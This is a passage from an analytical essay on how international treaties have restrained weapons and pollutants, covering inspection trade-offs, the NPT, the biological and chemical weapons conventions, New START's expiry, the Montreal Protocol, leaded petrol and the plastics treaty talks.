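Suppose satellites and spies detect only 20%, so the two states need inspectors, but inspectors thorough enough to detect more than 50% would learn so much that the rival would do better to attack. A deal can then work for the slower programme if detection is between 37.5% and 50%, but no deal can work for the faster one. If satellites alone detected 40%, the slower programme would need no inspectors.

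Coe and Vaynman conclude from the model that if inspectors could learn about cheating and nothing else, a deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon was. This assumes that a state responds when it catches its rival cheating. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, doubts this assumption. It argues that officials in Washington are reluctant to act on violations because they want to protect the negotiations, and that they keep complying long after the other side has stopped.

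History fits the trade-off fairly well. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the main naval powers limited their battleships without inspectors, because spies and journalists could see such ships under construction. The same powers failed to limit air forces. A factory could switch from airliners to bombers, so only close inspection would have caught cheating. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its military stocks had fallen. The naval limits held for over a decade, though governments kept competing in other weapons.

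The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but reached the SALT I agreements in 1972, after satellites had become good enough to count missile silos. Satellites couldn't reliably track the mobile missiles that the two countries wanted to eliminate in the 1980s, so American negotiators first demanded inspections at any time and place. They then realised that the United States couldn't accept such inspections itself. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 relied on more limited inspections. At a missile factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

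Iraq shows how the trade-off can mislead people. Saddam Hussein had suspended his nuclear, chemical and biological programmes by 1996, but he kept obstructing inspectors, especially at his palaces. The office that had concealed the weapons also guarded him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams while it supported plots to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman say the two sides would have avoided the 2003 war if inspections had posed no threat to him. That seems too confident, since some American officials wanted to remove him whatever inspectors found.

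The rivalries in the study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That share indicates how large those arms races were, but not how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

The trade-off is often worse for dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) gives two reasons. If the military version looks like the civilian one, inspectors must look more closely to tell them apart. If the technology is used throughout the economy and the armed forces, inspectors will see many other secrets. Limits are hardest to agree on when both are true.

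### Nuclear weapons

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed the Baruch Plan, which would hand control of dangerous nuclear work to an international authority. The authority would inspect every country, and no member of the UN Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. The Americans would give up their bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and did not want foreign inspectors moving freely through its territory. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

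The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970, was much less ambitious. It let five countries keep their nuclear weapons in return for a vague promise to work towards disarmament. The other members agreed not to acquire any and to open their civilian nuclear plants to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Coe and Vaynman would expect inspection to be easiest here, because plants that make bomb fuel are large, few and slow, and civilian sites contain fewer military secrets than bases do.

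Some members of the treaty cheated anyway. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the American research institute CSIS, lists Libya, Iran, Syria, North Korea and Iraq. After the Gulf War of 1991, investigators found that Iraq had a complete bomb design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, of which 25 would be enough for a bomb. Iraq may have been less than a year from a test. Until then, the IAEA had mostly checked the sites that governments told it about. Afterward it also looked for hidden ones, but it still missed a reactor in Syria that Israel bombed in 2007.

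According to the CSIS analysis, no country has built nuclear weapons while under NPT inspection. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. The treaty has no penalties of its own, so other countries have to impose them through sanctions or force. For example, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four had them at the time, perhaps seven did by the end of the 1970s, and nine do today. But the gap between 25 and nine doesn't measure what the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty achieved. Kennedy was describing a possibility, and he had a reason to sound alarmed because he was trying to win support for a ban on nuclear tests.

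### Biological and chemical weapons

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. His advisers thought germs were too slow and unpredictable to be much use to a country with nuclear weapons. Three years later, governments agreed on the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons but does not provide for inspectors.

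The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. From the early 1970s it ran much of the work through Biopreparat, an organisation that employed tens of thousands of people and posed as a maker of civilian drugs and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme existed.

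Governments later tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2001, after six years of talks, the United States rejected the draft because it thought inspectors would miss cheating and would expose its biological defences and its drug companies' secrets. If both objections were right, the draft failed both of Coe and Vaynman's tests.

A convention banning the production, possession and use of chemical weapons came into force in 1997, and inspectors check that its members comply. An inspected plant may cover sensitive equipment if it can satisfy the inspectors in some other way. Members declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023. The convention was much easier to negotiate because the two largest owners had agreed in 1990 to stop making the weapons and to destroy most of their stocks.

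The total includes only the weapons that governments declared. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after sarin (a nerve agent) killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. International investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin in 2017, as well as chlorine. Other members suspended Syria's vote in 2021, which was unlikely to deter a government fighting for survival. In 2018 somebody poisoned a former Russian spy with a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

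Even so, Sandberg thinks chemical weapons could be far more widespread than they are. He also credits a strong taboo with limiting the spread of biological weapons, which still have no inspectors.

### Blinding lasers

In October 1995 governments agreed on a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people permanently, and it came into force in July 1998. The Red Cross, which had campaigned for the ban, said at the time, in a statement Sandberg quotes, that governments had not done this since 1868, when they outlawed exploding bullets, the last militarily interesting weapon to be banned before it was used in battle.

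The protocol prohibits using or transferring these lasers, but not building them, and there are no inspections. Armies can still use lasers that dazzle people temporarily or damage sensors, which Sandberg says may partly get around the ban. Armies gave up little, since a soldier who can aim a laser at someone's eyes can usually aim a rifle too. The 1977 ban on weather modification as a weapon was similarly easy for governments to accept. The United States had seeded clouds over Vietnam to make it rain, but the results were unreliable.

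| Weapon | What states limited | How they check | Who broke the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Possession, for all NPT members except five | Inspectors at civilian sites, satellites, spies | Iraq, Libya, North Korea and others |
| Biological | Development, production and stockpiling | Mostly spies and voluntary reports | The Soviet Union, Iraq |
| Chemical | Production, possession and use | Inspectors at stockpiles and chemical plants | Syria, and Russia according to Britain |
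| Blinding lasers | Use and transfer | No inspection | No confirmed case |

The laser protocol has the best record, even without inspectors, because few armies wanted the weapon. The biological convention had no inspectors either, and one government that wanted the weapon broke the rule for about twenty years. Counting the treaties that states have kept is therefore a poor way to judge inspection unless the count also considers how much states wanted each weapon.

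### Do treaties change what states do?

Statisticians face the same difficulty. Nearly every country has joined the NPT, but countries that never wanted a bomb had the least reason to stay out.

Suppose 100 countries can join a treaty that has no effect. Eighty have no interest in the weapon, and all of them join. Of the other 20, four join and 16 stay out, and half of each group start a weapons programme. That is two of the 84 members (2.4%) and eight of the 16 outsiders (50%), so the treaty seems to cut the risk by a factor of about 20.

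CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes a review by the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu of 13 quantitative studies. Six studies found that NPT members were less likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons, and the other seven found mixed results or no clear relationship. The results are fragile because few countries have built a bomb, and historians disagree about when some secret programmes began and ended.

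In 2016 Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to address the selection problem by matching treaty members with non-members that had a similar estimated likelihood of joining in a given year and were similar on other measures. They estimated that a member had a 1.14% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 6.65% for a non-member.

This is the best statistical evidence that the NPT works, but matching can't account for ambitions that governments hide. The estimate exaggerates the treaty's effect if leaders who secretly want a bomb tend to stay out, and understates it if they tend to join, for cover or for help with civilian nuclear technology. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their result.

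Comparing members with non-members also misses some of a treaty's possible effects. A country that stays out may drop its own plans because it feels safer once its neighbours have joined, which narrows the gap between the two groups. Kaplow (2015) argues that agreements can matter even if they only attract states that already meant to comply, because other governments can learn something about a state's intentions when it joins several of them. In the arms-race example, a state might refrain only if it was 80% sure that its rival would too, so this information could change its decision.

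The effect of pressure from powerful countries is even harder to separate from that of the treaty. Taiwan and South Korea, for example, gave up nuclear programmes partly because the United States insisted. Sandberg thinks political pressure has done more than legal restrictions to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. *A subtle call to greatness* similarly argues that American dominance after the Cold War let Washington secure the NPT's indefinite extension in 1995, even though many countries considered the treaty unjust.

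Studies of treaties in general are less encouraging. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* combined published quantitative estimates and found exceptions only for trade and finance, and for treaties with a means of enforcement. The study covered six fields, including security and human rights, according to Democracy Without Borders. An average over such different fields is weak evidence about weapons treaties. When a government builds missiles, a rival will often build them too, but governments rarely respond to torture in a rival country by torturing their own citizens.

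In *Signing Away the Bomb*, Kaplow (2022) calls the NPT's success surprising because the treaty lacks many features of effective institutions. The evidence as a whole suggests that the treaty has made nuclear programmes harder to hide and easier to stop, but no one knows how many bombs it has prevented.

### Treaties in 2026

Several old restraints have ended recently. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 after Russia violated it. Both countries also left the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed members to fly over one another's territory (HCSS, 2024).

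New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reports that inspectors stopped their visits in 2020 because of covid and never resumed them. In 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation but promised to respect the limits.

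Both countries seem to have stayed within the treaty's limits until it expired. *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*, an ABC News report on the website of WHEE, a local station, says that Washington accused Russia of blocking inspections but never of exceeding the limits. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, says in the report that American intelligence can check compliance without Russia's help. The limits outlasted the inspections by almost six years, which supports Coe and Vaynman's view that states can limit what their rivals can already see. But satellites can't show how many warheads are inside a missile, so each side would probably have become less sure over time that the other was complying.

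Putin offered to keep the limits for another year, but the American government wanted a new treaty that included China. Messmer (2026) cites an estimate that China's arsenal doubled between 2020 and 2025. According to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), the United States and Russia each have about 4,000 warheads, and China may have about 1,000 by 2030. China refuses to negotiate while its arsenal is so much smaller than theirs, and Russia wants Britain and France included if China is.

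Negotiators agreed in February that new talks should start quickly (Africanews, *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires*, 2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. On 28 September, almost eight months after New START expired, a Kremlin spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

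Some of Russia's neighbours have also left or suspended their participation in weapons treaties. A 1997 convention bans anti-personnel landmines, which explode when someone steps on them, and a 2008 convention bans cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. More than 160 countries had joined the landmine convention, but Russia, China and the United States had not. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left it in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026. All five border Russia, which has laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine. Ukraine told the United Nations in 2025 that it was suspending its participation, although the convention does not allow for suspension. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munitions convention.

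These countries had accepted a ban that Russia, the neighbour they feared most, never joined. They were willing to take that risk while an invasion seemed unlikely, and left when it no longer did. The conventions still bind most of their members, but most members don't expect Russia to invade them.

The Washington Naval Treaty lasted about 14 years, the INF Treaty 31, New START 15 and Finland's membership of the landmine convention about 13 and a half. These four average about 18 years, but that is not a reliable estimate of how long arms control typically lasts, because it includes only restraints that have ended. The NPT is 56 years old, and the ban on blinding lasers has been in force for 28 years. The four that ended suggest that a restraint can end soon after the conditions that made it acceptable change, whether through a new rival such as China or a more threatening neighbour.

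Poor relations between rivals don't rule out new agreements. War on the Rocks notes that states have managed arms control in tense times as well as calm ones. The SALT I agreements, for example, came during the Vietnam War. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can also make agreements possible.

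### Did the bomb spread because it was decisive?

Barnett and colleagues cite nuclear weapons as evidence that people can't give up a technology that gives a decisive advantage. The strongest rivals all built them. The Baruch Plan, the one serious attempt to prevent a nuclear arms race before it began, failed within months. Only South Africa has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up, and it did so as the Cold War ended and the threats around it receded.

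Most countries that could have built the bomb did not. Dozens have the money and skill, according to the CSIS analysis. Maas writes on Verfassungsblog that governments undertook or considered about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Ten countries, including South Africa, have built nuclear weapons, so only about a quarter to a third of those programmes succeeded. Some of the others may hardly have got beyond discussion, so this low share probably exaggerates how much governments gave up.

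A determinist could answer that many of these countries didn't build nuclear weapons because they had a substitute, such as the American weapons that protected West Germany and Japan. This is a good explanation, and it fits Barnett and colleagues' rule that restraint works when a close substitute exists. But it also means the number of nuclear states depends on alliances, which governments choose to make and can end.

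The determinist reading is much better at explaining why the great powers built nuclear weapons than why so few other countries did. The NPT came too late to prevent the bomb, but it probably helped limit how many governments got one. If American allies started building their own bombs after losing confidence in American protection, that would suggest the alliances had done more than the treaty to keep the bomb from spreading.

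## Phasing out pollutants

The damage a pollutant does is an unwanted side effect, whereas an army wants a weapon for the harm it can do. A company that gives up a pollutant therefore loses only a way of keeping food cold or an engine running smoothly. If another chemical does the same job at a similar price, the company can go on selling refrigerators, and its customers may not notice the change.

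Cheating also matters less with ozone-destroying chemicals than with self-copying robots, as Bostrom remarked. Suppose factories emit the same amount of a gas every year and each molecule lasts 50 years in the air on average. The amount in the air settles at a steady level, say 100 units. If every factory stops, 37 units are left after 50 years. If 5% of the emissions continue, about 40 are left, so the cheating has made little difference.

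Now suppose 100 laboratories could each make a weapon that would cause a global catastrophe, and each has a 1% chance of releasing it in any year. If a ban closes 95 of them, the chance that at least one of the other five releases the weapon within 50 years is still 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 92%. A 95% success rate, which achieves nearly everything in the first case, therefore achieves almost nothing here.

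### The Montreal Protocol

Chemists developed CFCs in 1928 to replace refrigerants that were toxic or flammable. CFCs were neither, and they were cheap, so companies also used them in spray cans, foam and air conditioners, and to clean microchips.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs could destroy ozone in the stratosphere, where it absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light. More ultraviolet light at ground level would cause more skin cancer and cataracts. The United States, Canada and the Scandinavian countries soon banned CFCs in most spray cans, which was easy because pump sprays and roll-on deodorants work about as well. American regulators proposed freezing other uses in 1980, but industry blocked the proposal. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) recounts that manufacturers gave up their research on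 substitutes around 1981. They expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and no government seemed likely to require them.

British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, six months before scientists firmly attributed the hole to CFCs. Luck played a part in the agreement. Britain, the main European opponent of regulation, had just handed the presidency of the European Community to countries that supported it. President Ronald Reagan, who had twice had skin cancers removed, unexpectedly overruled his own officials.

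The first cuts were modest. Richer countries promised to halve their production and use of CFCs by 1998.

Members also agreed not to trade CFCs, or products containing them, with countries outside the treaty, and threatened to extend the ban to products made with them. Without such limits, a country could have stayed out and taken over the business that members gave up. The penalty for staying out grew as more countries joined. Suppose staying out saves a country $50 million a year but costs it $1 million a year in lost trade for each member. The country is better off staying out if the treaty has 20 members, but joining if it has 60.

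A threat was not enough to persuade poorer countries to join. China and India expected to need many more refrigerators and saw no reason to pay for a problem that richer countries had caused. The treaty already gave poorer countries an extra ten years to make the cuts. In 1990 richer members also set up a fund to cover the extra cost of switching, and it has since provided more than $4 billion. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every country in the world has now ratified the treaty.

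Members then tightened the limits. In London in 1990 they replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date for richer countries forward to 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010. Members can speed up the cuts for a chemical already on the list without asking every parliament to ratify the change, which made tightening the limits much quicker. World production and use of CFCs fell by more than 80% within a decade.

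### Whether the substitutes came first

Many people think the treaty succeeded because companies already had substitutes. If so, governments only agreed to something that was about to happen anyway, and we can learn little from the case about harmful technologies that have no replacement yet. Some economic theory supports this view by predicting that countries will sign only those environmental treaties that cost them little.

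Dugoua tested this by counting patents and scientific papers that mentioned any of the 14 chemicals experts had considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. She searched about 2.6 million American patents and 1.8 million journal articles. Mentions could have increased after 1987 simply because chemists were publishing more, so she compared them with mentions of hazardous air pollutants, such as benzene and formaldehyde, which have similar industrial uses but no connection with ozone. She chose the 28 pollutants whose mentions had followed the most similar trend before 1987.

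Before the treaty, the average substitute appeared in about five new patents and two papers a year. Afterward, it appeared in about 21 more patents and 13 more papers a year than the comparison predicted, an increase of almost 400% for patents and more than 500% for papers.

Many patents name several of the chemicals, so this method counts some patents more than once. Dugoua therefore also treated the 14 as a single chemical and compared it with a weighted mix of air pollutants that had matched it closely up to 1985. This gives increases of about 135% for patents and 180% for papers. The smaller estimates are probably safer to rely on, and they are still large.

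Patents climbed gradually after governments signed the treaty, and the increase is statistically clear only from 1989. If companies had done the research earlier and kept it secret until the treaty made it valuable, patents should have jumped as soon as governments signed. Patents also rose about as much for substitutes that don't go into consumer products, which suggests that public alarm about the ozone hole didn't drive the research.

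However, her list of chemicals may understate activity before the treaty. Twelve of the 14 come from a report published in December 1988, more than a year after the treaty. A list from 1980 might have included chemicals that companies studied and then dropped.

Some evidence points the other way. Dialogue Earth reports that DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, identified the chemical HFC-134a as a possible replacement in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. HFC-134a later became the leading substitute.

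Both accounts are partly right. Chemists had known most of the candidate substitutes for decades, but they still had to find out whether the chemicals were toxic and how to make them cheaply, and engineers had to adapt equipment to use them. Most of that work came after the treaty. Companies had time to do it because they could make the early cuts largely by recycling CFCs and wasting less.

A modest treaty can lead to a strict one by prompting companies to find cheaper ways to cut pollutants. Suppose governments value each percentage point cut from a pollutant's production at $4 million. The first 50 points cost $1 million each and the other 50 cost $6 million each, so governments agree only to halve production. If the first cut prompts research that lowers the cost of the remaining points to $3 million each, a complete ban becomes worthwhile. Dugoua thinks the Montreal Protocol worked roughly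 like this. The first cut has to be binding, since companies that expect to escape it have no reason to do the research.

### The return of CFC-11

In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that somebody was probably making CFC-11 again. Manufacturers had once used this gas to make insulating foam, but countries had reported almost no production since 2006. The amount in the air was still falling, but after 2012 it fell only about half as fast as before. The scientists estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%.

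The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted foam makers in China. Eighteen companies in ten provinces admitted using CFC-11, mostly because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace about 7,000 tonnes a year of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. That was at least 40 to 60% of the global rise. Nobody has firmly located the rest, partly because many regions have no monitoring station downwind.

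The Chinese authorities inspected foam makers and shut down illegal production. Global emissions fell from about 70,000 tonnes in 2018 to 52,000 in 2019, roughly their level before the rise. Eastern China emitted only about 5,000 tonnes of the 2019 total. Much of the gas still being emitted leaks from old foam and equipment.

Bostrom's remark holds up well here. The extra 13,000 tonnes a year was about 4% of the world's annual emissions in the late 1980s, so several years of cheating slowed the ozone layer's recovery but did not reverse it.

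China's CFC-11 emissions were also much easier to prove than a secret weapons programme. A scientist who samples the air on a Korean island can tell how much CFC-11 is blowing over from China but learns nothing about how to attack the country. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security therefore hardly arises. Even so, nobody reported the emissions for about five years.

### How far the ozone layer has recovered

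The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme publish a scientific assessment of the ozone layer every four years. The 2022 assessment, cited in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, projects that if policies stay the same, ozone will return to its 1980 level around 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Since about 2000, the level of ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica has fallen roughly a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole appeared. The full report of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

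The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to progress because it depends heavily on the weather. In 2025 the hole was the fifth smallest since 1992. In 2026 it was the largest in a decade, reaching 10.5 million square miles in September. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) attributes its size to unusually strong winds around the pole, which prolonged the loss of ozone. NASA and NOAA scientists think the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if the air had held as much ozone-depleting gas as it did in 2000. They expect it to recover by the 2070s, a little later than the 2022 assessment's date for Antarctica, though the two estimates may define recovery differently.

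Some of the remaining emissions are legal. The treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals, because negotiators assumed only about 0.5% would escape. The world can tolerate a slow leak of these gases, but Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, conclude that such industrial emissions are delaying the ozone layer's recovery.

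### Leaded petrol

It took almost a century to get rid of leaded petrol, although no country had to wait for its rivals to act. Lead from car exhausts mostly settles close to where people drive, so a country that bans leaded petrol protects its own children even if its neighbours don't. Much of the delay came from resistance by the companies that sold the lead, rather than from rivalry between states.

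In 1921 Thomas Midgley, who later led the development of CFCs at General Motors, found that small amounts of tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, which happens when fuel burns at the wrong moment. Ethanol also prevented knocking, but General Motors could patent the use of the lead compound and had little prospect of controlling ethanol.

Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous. In October 1924 five workers died after making the additive at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey, and several cities and states banned leaded petrol. The manufacturers stopped selling it in 1925 while a government committee investigated. After a few months of study, the committee found no good grounds for a ban but recommended further research. For the next forty years, much of that research came from Robert Kehoe, a scientist paid by the industry. He argued that people naturally carry some lead in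 their bodies and that it does no harm below a certain level.

In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson challenged this. He had noticed lead contamination everywhere while measuring the age of the Earth, and he estimated that Americans had about 100 times the natural amount of lead in their bodies.

Concern about smog did at least as much as concern about lead poisoning to start the phase-out of leaded petrol. Most new American cars from 1975 had catalytic converters to clean their exhaust, and lead ruins a converter, so the government required petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel. It also ordered refiners to use less lead to protect people's health. Ethyl Corporation, which made the lead additive, challenged this order in court and lost in 1976. The average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990, though part of the fall came from removing lead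 from food cans.

Refiners could adapt because they had other ways to prevent knocking, but the companies that made the lead additive had much less to sell in its place. That may be why they kept resisting for so long. DuPont, by contrast, could replace its CFCs with its own substitutes. More than 100 countries still used leaded petrol in 2002, when the UN Environment Programme began a campaign against it with governments, oil companies and carmakers. In 2010 the chemical company Innospec admitted bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia to keep buying its additive. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, nearly 97 years after the deaths in New Jersey. Many small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

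### Regrettable substitution

A regrettable substitution replaces a harmful product with one that turns out to be harmful too. Some American refiners, for example, replaced the lead in gasoline with a compound called MTBE, which leaked from storage tanks and polluted groundwater.

CFCs replaced toxic and flammable refrigerants but damaged the ozone layer. A molecule of CFC-12, once the standard gas in household refrigerators, contains two chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone. Replacing one chlorine atom with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, which does much less damage. HFCs contain no chlorine and don't deplete ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases.

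| Refrigerant | Ozone damage, CFC-11 = 1 | Warming per kilogram over 100 years, CO₂ = 1 | Other drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | about 1 | about 10,000 | |
| HCFC-22 | about 0.05 | about 1,800 | |
| HFC-134a | 0 | about 1,400 | |
| HFO-1234yf | 0 | under 5 | Slightly flammable, and leaves a long-lived acid |
| Isobutane | 0 | under 5 | Flammable |

HFCs were still an improvement on CFCs, even for the climate. A kilogram of HFC-134a causes about a seventh as much warming as a kilogram of CFC-12. But demand for cooling is growing fast, and Du Toit (2023), in *Strengthening the global regulation of hydrofluorocarbons under the Montreal Protocol*, notes that air conditioning and refrigeration account for over 80% of HFC use. The switch to HFCs is regrettable mainly compared with a switch to gases such as isobutane, which some European manufacturers were already using in refrigerators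 in the early 1990s.

In 2016 members of the Montreal Protocol met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to reduce HFCs as well. Richer countries must cut their use by 85% by 2036, and most poorer ones by 80% by 2045. The Kigali Amendment has 164 parties, according to WMO. *Ozone layer recovers, limiting global warming by 0.5 Celsius* (Braun, 2023) reports an estimate that the amendment will prevent 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

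Although HFCs don't harm ozone, governments added them to the ozone treaty because it had helped to spread their use as substitutes and already had a fund, regular scientific assessments and a tested way of limiting trade. The negotiators in 1987 didn't need to find a perfect substitute, because members could restrict a harmful one later. Members may next restrict HFO-1234yf, which carmakers now use in air conditioners. It breaks down within weeks into trifluoroacetic acid, which builds up in water, and scientists disagree about how much harm this does.

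### Plastics

In March 2022 the UN Environment Assembly decided that countries should negotiate a binding treaty on plastic pollution, covering everything from production to disposal. They planned to finish within two years, according to CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026). But talks in Busan in late 2024 and in Geneva in August 2025 ended without agreement, and the chair then resigned. According to EIN Presswire's *Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee on Plastic Pollution*, countries met for one day in February 2026 to choose a new chair and fill other posts, but held no substantive negotiations.

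In spring 2026, negotiators still planned to resume formal talks on a plastics treaty later that year, according to The New Indian Express' *UN Plastics treaty talks regain momentum*. They have since settled for informal meetings, including four days in Bangkok in September. News' *Bangkok talks seek to bridge divisions over global plastics treaty* (2026) reports that Greenpeace complained the talks excluded journalists and campaigners. Formal negotiations are expected to resume in Nairobi in March 2027, and the new chair, Julio Cordano, thinks countries could reach a deal there.

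The main dispute is about how much plastic the world makes. About 100 countries want the treaty to deal with the growth of production, according to an Associated Press report published by KSL, *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*. The United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers oppose any limit, and the United States would rather improve waste management and reuse. In December 2026 Cordano offered negotiators a guide with optional wording that would leave production out of the treaty. An earlier version had already bracketed a sentence calling current production unsustainable, according to Packaging Insights' *New UN Global Plastics Treaty document omits accountability mechanisms, NGO warns*. Amy Youngman of the Environmental Investigation Agency, the group that questioned China's foam makers, said the new guide "reads like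 the U.S. and Saudi wish list".

Plastic pollution resembles CFC pollution in two helpful ways. Nobody wants plastic in the sea, and a treaty would still do a lot of good if a few factories ignored it. But the plastics industry lacks a substitute that would replace its lost sales. DuPont could sell HFCs to its former CFC customers, whereas an oil company that sells less plastic cannot easily make up the loss with glass bottles or refill schemes, which are mostly run by other companies. Plastic also has thousands of uses, and some replacements are heavier or let food spoil sooner.

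Dugoua's results give some reason for hope, since most of the work on CFC substitutes came after governments had agreed on the first cut. Countries could begin with a few easily replaced plastic products, as they did with spray cans, and go further as alternatives improve. But the Montreal Protocol limited production from the start, so members could turn a 50% cut into a ban by changing a number and a date. If the plastics treaty doesn't limit production, its members will have no such limit to tighten.

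## Speeding up protective and substitute technologies

Governments and charities can try to speed up the development of a replacement for a harmful technology, or a defence against it, instead of waiting for everyone to accept a ban. Countries would find it much easier to limit plastic, for example, if the alternatives were already cheap and good. A ban may fail if one laboratory in a hundred ignores it, but a vaccine needs only one successful developer and one willing payer. Sandberg points out that this turns the unilateralist's curse into a blessing, because a good project will go ahead if one funder accepts it, even if most wrongly reject it.

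### Why markets supply too little protection

People who buy protection often get only part of the benefit. Suppose an air filter costs an employer $600, saves the employer $400 in sick leave, and spares the employees' families and fellow bus passengers $1,000 worth of illness. The filter is worth $1,400 altogether, but the employer won't buy it, because the other beneficiaries don't pay.

Inventors have a similar problem. A company that spends a billion dollars on a vaccine may have to sell it to a few governments, which can demand a low price once the company has spent the money. A company that expects this may never develop the vaccine.

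Demand also tends to appear only after people have been hurt. In 2005 scientists reported that an experimental Ebola vaccine protected monkeys. Few people who could pay for it were at risk, and no company put it through large human trials until the West African epidemic of 2013 to 2016, which killed more than 11,000 people. A 2015 trial in Guinea found that it worked very well.

Drago is more optimistic about markets. He argues that a harmful technology creates a "countermarket" for products that reduce the harm, and that this market grows with the harm. This works if the victims know what is hurting them, can afford the remedy and survive long enough to buy it. It works badly for a catastrophe that has never happened, because a company can't point to past customers. Drago's favourite example, renewable energy, depended on governments and investors who paid for it before it could compete.

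### Why researchers follow the leader

Directed technical change is a shift in what inventors invent in response to prices, taxes, subsidies and rules. In *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012) modeled this in an economy that can use a clean input, such as wind power, or a dirty one, such as coal power. A fixed number of researchers choose which input to work on, and each success improves a machine by a set percentage over the previous version.

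If coal technology is ahead of wind, a researcher has two reasons to work on coal. The same percentage improvement produces a better machine, and more customers will buy it. One reason to work on wind is that the lagging product is scarcer and sells at a higher price. When buyers can easily switch between the two, coal's head start and larger market outweigh wind's higher price, so researchers keep improving coal and its lead grows.

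Let A be the level of technology in each field, and suppose research is equally likely to succeed in both. Ignoring a small correction, the reward for clean research relative to dirty research is

(A_clean / A_dirty)^((1 − α)(ε − 1)).

Here α is the share of income spent on machines, which Acemoglu and colleagues set at one third. The elasticity of substitution, ε, measures how readily buyers switch between clean and dirty power. If clean power becomes 1% cheaper relative to dirty power, buyers increase their ratio of clean to dirty power by ε%.

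Suppose clean technology is half as advanced as dirty technology. If ε is 2.5, the exponent is 1 and clean research pays half as well as dirty research, so a subsidy must at least double the rewards of clean research to attract researchers. If ε is 4, the exponent is 2 and clean research pays a quarter as well.

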